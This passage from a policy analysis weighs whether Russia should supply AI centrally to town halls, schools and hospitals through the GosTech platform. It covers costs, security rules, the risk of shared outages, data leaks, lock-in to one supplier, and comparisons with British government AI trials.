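Demand also goes well beyond letters. *Распространение искусственного интеллекта в регионах* (Abashkin, Zinina and Sakhno, 2025), a Higher School of Economics study, uses a state survey of more than 15,000 large and medium-sized organisations that had AI in 2024. Two thirds used it to process images and half to support decisions, but only 36% used it for text. The survey covers companies as well as public bodies, so it is a rough guide to what a town hall wants. Still, a platform that offered only language models would not cover the most common use, image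 processing.

A sceptic could reply that reading and writing are often not what slows an office down. Writing a letter about a pothole faster, for example, doesn't get the pothole filled sooner. Governors may also introduce AI mainly to improve their place in the federal digital ranking, whether or not it helps.

Central supply partly answers this objection because it lets offices find out at little cost whether they need the service. An office could try a shared service for three months and then drop it, while one that had bought a server would feel pressure to keep using it. This only works if offices are free to stop, so the evidence of need supports an optional service much better than a compulsory one.

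### Money and specialists

Few small institutions could run an AI system properly by themselves, and the best evidence is the security rules they would have to follow. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which sets the rules for protecting state data, issued Order No. 117 in April 2025. The order took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced one from 2013 (ibtrans.ru, 2026).

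Korotkova and Selifanov (2026) compared the two orders in *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период*. The new order also covers municipal systems and those of state institutions. An accompanying document describes 96 protective measures and 18 kinds of activity, and each operator selects those that apply to its system. Operators have between 24 hours and seven days to fix security holes, which may mean calling staff in at night, and must send FSTEC a security score every six months. Korotkova and Selifanov also point to a shortage of qualified people. A town hall with one IT employee would plainly struggle to do all this, though Korotkova and Selifanov have a reason to stress the difficulty because they are proposing software to automate some of the work.

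The regional figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Moscow and the surrounding region have 18.5% of the organisations that use AI, which Abashkin and colleagues describe as part of a significant concentration. But about 15% of Russia's people live there, so the imbalance is modest. Another 27 regions had fewer than 100 such organisations each, including Yamalo-Nenets, a gas-producing region that is among the richest in the country. Some regions have few AI users because they have few large organisations.

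Even an institution that can't afford a server doesn't necessarily need GosTech. It could rent computing from a commercial cloud, share a system with its region, or buy a finished product, such as those Rostelecom has offered regional governments, according to CNews. CNews also reported in September 2026 that the Federal Security Service now requires certified encryption for outside cloud services that support state systems, which makes renting harder. A large cloud company could probably meet that requirement, but it would be much harder for each town to check that the company had done so. A federal or regional body could check once for everyone.

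### When sharing is cheaper

A small model shows how much sharing could save. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose $N$ institutions each pay $F$ a year for a server. Together they pay $NF$. If they share a pool that needs only $S$ servers, the servers cost $SF$, and connecting each institution to the pool costs $c$ a year. Sharing is cheaper when

$$SF + Nc < NF, \quad \text{or} \quad c < F\left(1 - \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

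If 100 institutions each run their own server at 10 million roubles a year, they spend 1 billion roubles a year in total. Sharing 20 servers at the same price would cost 200 million. That saves 800 million before connection costs, so sharing is cheaper if connecting each institution costs less than 8 million roubles a year.

The pool can have fewer servers than there are institutions because they don't all need one at the same moment. Suppose each institution needs a full server a tenth of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten of the 100 will need one at once, and more than 20 will need one less than 0.1% of the time. Russia's size also spreads out demand, since offices in Vladivostok start work seven hours before those in Moscow.

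This stops working when the peaks coincide. If the government announced a new benefit, every town hall could get a flood of questions the same morning. Constant use is also a problem, because a city that analyses road-camera video day and night would never free its share of the servers for others. The pool can be smaller if some work, such as drafting replies to letters, waits until the evening, but a doctor with a patient in the room needs an answer immediately.

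| Situation, with 100 institutions | Servers in the pool | Highest connection cost at which sharing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks rarely coincide | 20 | 8 million roubles |
| The same, with a complete second pool in reserve | 40 | 6 million roubles |
| Half the institutions need a full server at once | 50 | 5 million roubles |
| All of them need a full server at once | 100 | Zero |

The model leaves out the staff who run the pool. If they cost 200 million roubles a year, the limit in the first row falls from 8 million to 6 million. However, central buying could lower the price per server.

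A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes each institution would otherwise buy its own server. Few town halls would spend 10 million roubles on a server to answer letters. More realistically, they would rent a small part of somebody else's. In the first row, each institution's share of the pool costs 2 million roubles. If a commercial cloud charged 1.5 million for the same capacity, GosTech would be the more expensive choice, even though it cost far less than owning a server. The cost of connecting the office's records would hardly affect the choice, because the office would pay it either way.

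So the cost argument supports pooling computing capacity, which commercial clouds also do. The argument is stronger in Russia, where a shortage of AI chips makes an idle server especially wasteful. But the government could avoid that waste by buying capacity from several clouds and giving institutions access to it, without running all the servers itself.

### Leading regions and the rest

Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko has made a separate argument for central supply, based on fairness. At the Infotech forum in Tyumen in October 2025, he said the government wanted to balance "encouraging digital leadership" with "digital equality among regions", according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko emphasizes the experience of implementing AI* (2025). Ready-made federal AI would give every region access, while the digital ranking would encourage regions to do more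 themselves.

This is a sensible division of labour. Without a federal service, residents of a poor region might wait longer for a reply just because their governor had less to spend on software. The regional survey offers some support for starting with language models. In remote Tuva, Yakutia and Chukotka, few organisations use AI, but more than three quarters of those that do already process text with it. The evidence is weak because so few organisations are involved.

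However, equal access would not produce equal results, because how well the letters tool works depends on each town's own records. If the government wants equal results, it may have to spend more on records and internet connections in the weaker regions than on the AI.

Neither Mishustin nor Grigorenko is reported as saying whether regions that already have their own systems should keep them, connect them to GosTech or replace them. Tatarstan is one such region. Its street monitoring was Grigorenko's main example in Tyumen. The following month, he gave the region an award for its performance in the ranking, according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *The Digital Solutions Forum in Moscow emphasizes the leadership of Tatarstan* (2025).

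Under the model, most leaders would probably rather keep their own systems. Suppose a region has already bought its server and pays only 3 million roubles a year to run it. A place in the pool costs 2 million, so switching makes sense only if connection costs less than 1 million. For a region starting from nothing, the limit is 8 million. The region that switched would also lose what its staff had learned by building its system, unless the new system used that knowledge.

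It would be better to let leading regions become suppliers. The 2026 GosTech law allows companies controlled by a region to own components of the platform, so Tatarstan could in principle offer its software to other regions through it. The ranking could then credit a region when another adopts its software. This would reward regions for building useful tools and help others benefit from them, whereas compulsory replacement would discourage regions from building anything before the federal government does.

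### One failure, many offices

Mishustin described the main danger of putting everything on one platform in the same speech, when he said the failure of "one cloud service or software component" must on no account cause mass disruption to production and vital services, Vesti.ru reported. He was speaking about digital platforms in fields such as industry, farming and transport, and said the government had begun preparing strategies for platforms and autonomous systems. But he mentioned government agencies as well as businesses, and the warning also applies to a platform that supplies AI to hospitals and town halls "in one package".

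The two ideas are compatible, but only if the government pays for spare capacity. Suppose 100 offices have their own servers and each server is down 1% of the time. Each office loses about 88 hours a year, but on average only one office is down at any moment. A professionally run central platform might be down only 0.1% of the time. Each office would then lose less than nine hours a year, but all 100 would be down at the same time.

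For citizens' letters, that is a good trade. For hospitals it may not be. When one hospital's system fails, an ambulance can take patients to another, but if every hospital in a region loses the same tool at once, there is nowhere to send them. Hospitals would need a second system or a practised way of working without AI. A reserve pool in another data centre, at the cost shown in the table, would protect against a fire or a power cut, but not against a faulty update that the operator installs in both places. The operator could guard against that by installing each update in a few offices first.

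The existing rules don't guarantee fast recovery. According to Korotkova and Selifanov, Order 117 allows between 24 hours and four weeks to restore a system, and requires operators to test recovery from backups only once every two years. A service that many institutions rely on should have much stricter terms.

A shared AI tool can also spread mistakes without any technical fault. Suppose the letters tool misapplies a new housing rule and gets 1% of replies wrong. If one office would send ten bad letters a month, 100 offices would send 1,000. Separate tools would make different mistakes, and a resident who got a strange answer from one town might notice that a neighbouring town gave a different one.

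Centralisation would make errors easier to find and fix, though. A hundred offices reporting the same error would reveal it faster than one, and a single correction would fix it everywhere. Order 117 already has a provision on statistical criteria and responding to unreliable answers, as Anton Basharin (2026) of Swordfish Security explained in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*. The method he presented for testing AI systems has 117 requirements of its own, and he estimated that automation can do 70–80% of the work, with experts doing the rest. No town hall could do that testing alone, so this is one of the better arguments for a central service. But the method does not yet cover AI agents or retrieval from an office's records.

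### Leaks and the rules for AI in state systems

If towns used a shared platform instead of separate letters tools, an attacker who broke in might get every customer's letters rather than one town's, depending on how the platform's developers had separated the customers' data.

Supporters of a state platform can point out that officials may otherwise paste documents into whatever chatbot they like. Bosenko (2026) reported in *Корректировка подхода к построению системы защиты* that 30 times as much confidential Russian information reached ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025 as in the previous year. The slides give neither a source nor a starting figure, so the number is weak evidence. The legal risk is better supported. A Moscow court has for the first time treated sending data to an AI service as a leak, according to *Дайджест ИБ-регулирования* (2026) from SearchInform, a company that sells security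 software. An approved tool is safer than an unapproved one if staff are going to use AI anyway, but a region or a private supplier could also provide one.

On 24 August 2026, FSTEC published a draft amendment to Order 117 with detailed requirements for AI in state systems, and planned for it to take effect on 1 March 2027. According to ComNews, an operator would have to put AI models in a separate part of its network, require strong multi-factor login, give users only the access they need, and record what they do there. If a model handled restricted information or performed important functions, the operator would also have to filter requests and answers, limit the number of requests, and restrict what the model could do. The operator would have to control the access rights of AI agents, which can take actions themselves, and prevent them from interfering with the system's resources.

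Most of this is easier to do once, centrally, than to repeat many times. GosTech could supply the separate network segment, the login and the filters. The limits on requests would also save money by lowering peak demand, which determines how many servers the pool needs.

But the draft would leave some of the work with the institutions. When an outside contractor supplies the AI, the operator of the information system must set the protective measures in its own internal standards. It is unclear whether a school that used an AI service on GosTech would count as an operator. If so, the digital ministry could give the school a standard text to adopt, so that the headteacher would not have to write one. Some institutions would also have to report attacks to the national incident centre, for which a Federal Security Service order in August set a default limit of 24 hours.

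FSTEC's explanatory note says the changes will need no extra money from the federal budget, which leaves open what regions and towns will pay. Sergei Shcherbakov, technical director of the software company Stakhanovets, gave ComNews a rough estimate that AI products could rise in price by between a few per cent and 15–20%. His company would be selling some of these products. He said the main extra work would be recording the content of requests and answers, as well as that somebody had used the model.

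Those records would create risks of their own. On a shared platform, they could include residents' letters from all over the country and everything officials had asked about them. Such a collection would be a very attractive target for thieves, and it would let federal officials look through the daily work of any town hall unless the rules prevented it. The simplest protection is to keep each institution's records under its own encryption key and delete them after a fixed period.

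### Changing supplier

Grigorenko told Vesti.ru in September 2026 that AI models must compete with each other "because this gives quality". A single package could easily weaken that competition. Once 100 offices have written their templates for one model, trained their staff on it and tested it on their old letters, they will be reluctant to switch to another.

Suppose moving to another model would cost each of the 100 offices 500,000 roubles. The current supplier could then charge them up to 50 million roubles more in total than an equally good competitor before switching would save money. The offices would have a strong negotiating position before signing the first contract, because a supplier would badly want so large a customer, but their position would be much weaker at renewal.

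Sberbank would be in a particularly strong position because it could end up supplying both the platform's software and, with GigaChat, the AI on it. There may also be few replacements to choose from. KKMP notes that a law in force since March 2026 changed how software is admitted to state systems and critical infrastructure, and the coming requirements for domestic models will narrow the choice further.

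The usual remedy is to put a common interface between the applications and the models, so that the letters tool can send the same request to any model. The digital ministry could keep at least two models running and send a small share of real work to the second, to test whether it could switch before it had to. Institutions should also keep the rights to their templates, test letters and corrected drafts. None of this is technically difficult, but it has to be in the first contract, because a supplier has little reason to agree to it once its customers can't easily leave.

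### Two British comparisons

The UK government has tried both a general assistant and a specialised application across several public bodies, and has published results for both.

From October to December 2024, about 20,000 officials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the office software they already had. The Government Digital Service, which coordinated the trial, reported in June 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That would be a large gain, but the users estimated the savings themselves. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licences over the same months and published the results in August 2025. Its staff also reported saving time on some tasks, but the department found no good evidence that this had made it more productive.

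The other case is closer to the letters office. A central team of government developers built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to official consultations by theme. The Scottish government used it in 2025 to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. Later that year, the UK government reported that Consult had sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which brought the total to about 24 hours, still very little time for that many responses.

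Consult is good evidence that a central team can build one tool for many public bodies, but it is an unusually easy case because the tool needs only a file of responses and doesn't have to be connected to local records. Copilot also avoided much of this integration work because the officials' documents and email were already in Microsoft's systems, whereas Russian municipalities have no such common system.

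GosTech could therefore begin with tasks that need little local information, such as sorting letters by subject, summarising long documents and taking minutes. Those services would be quick to connect and easy to replace, and an outage would delay work without endangering anyone. GosTech could later add replies that depend on local records, in towns whose records are ready.
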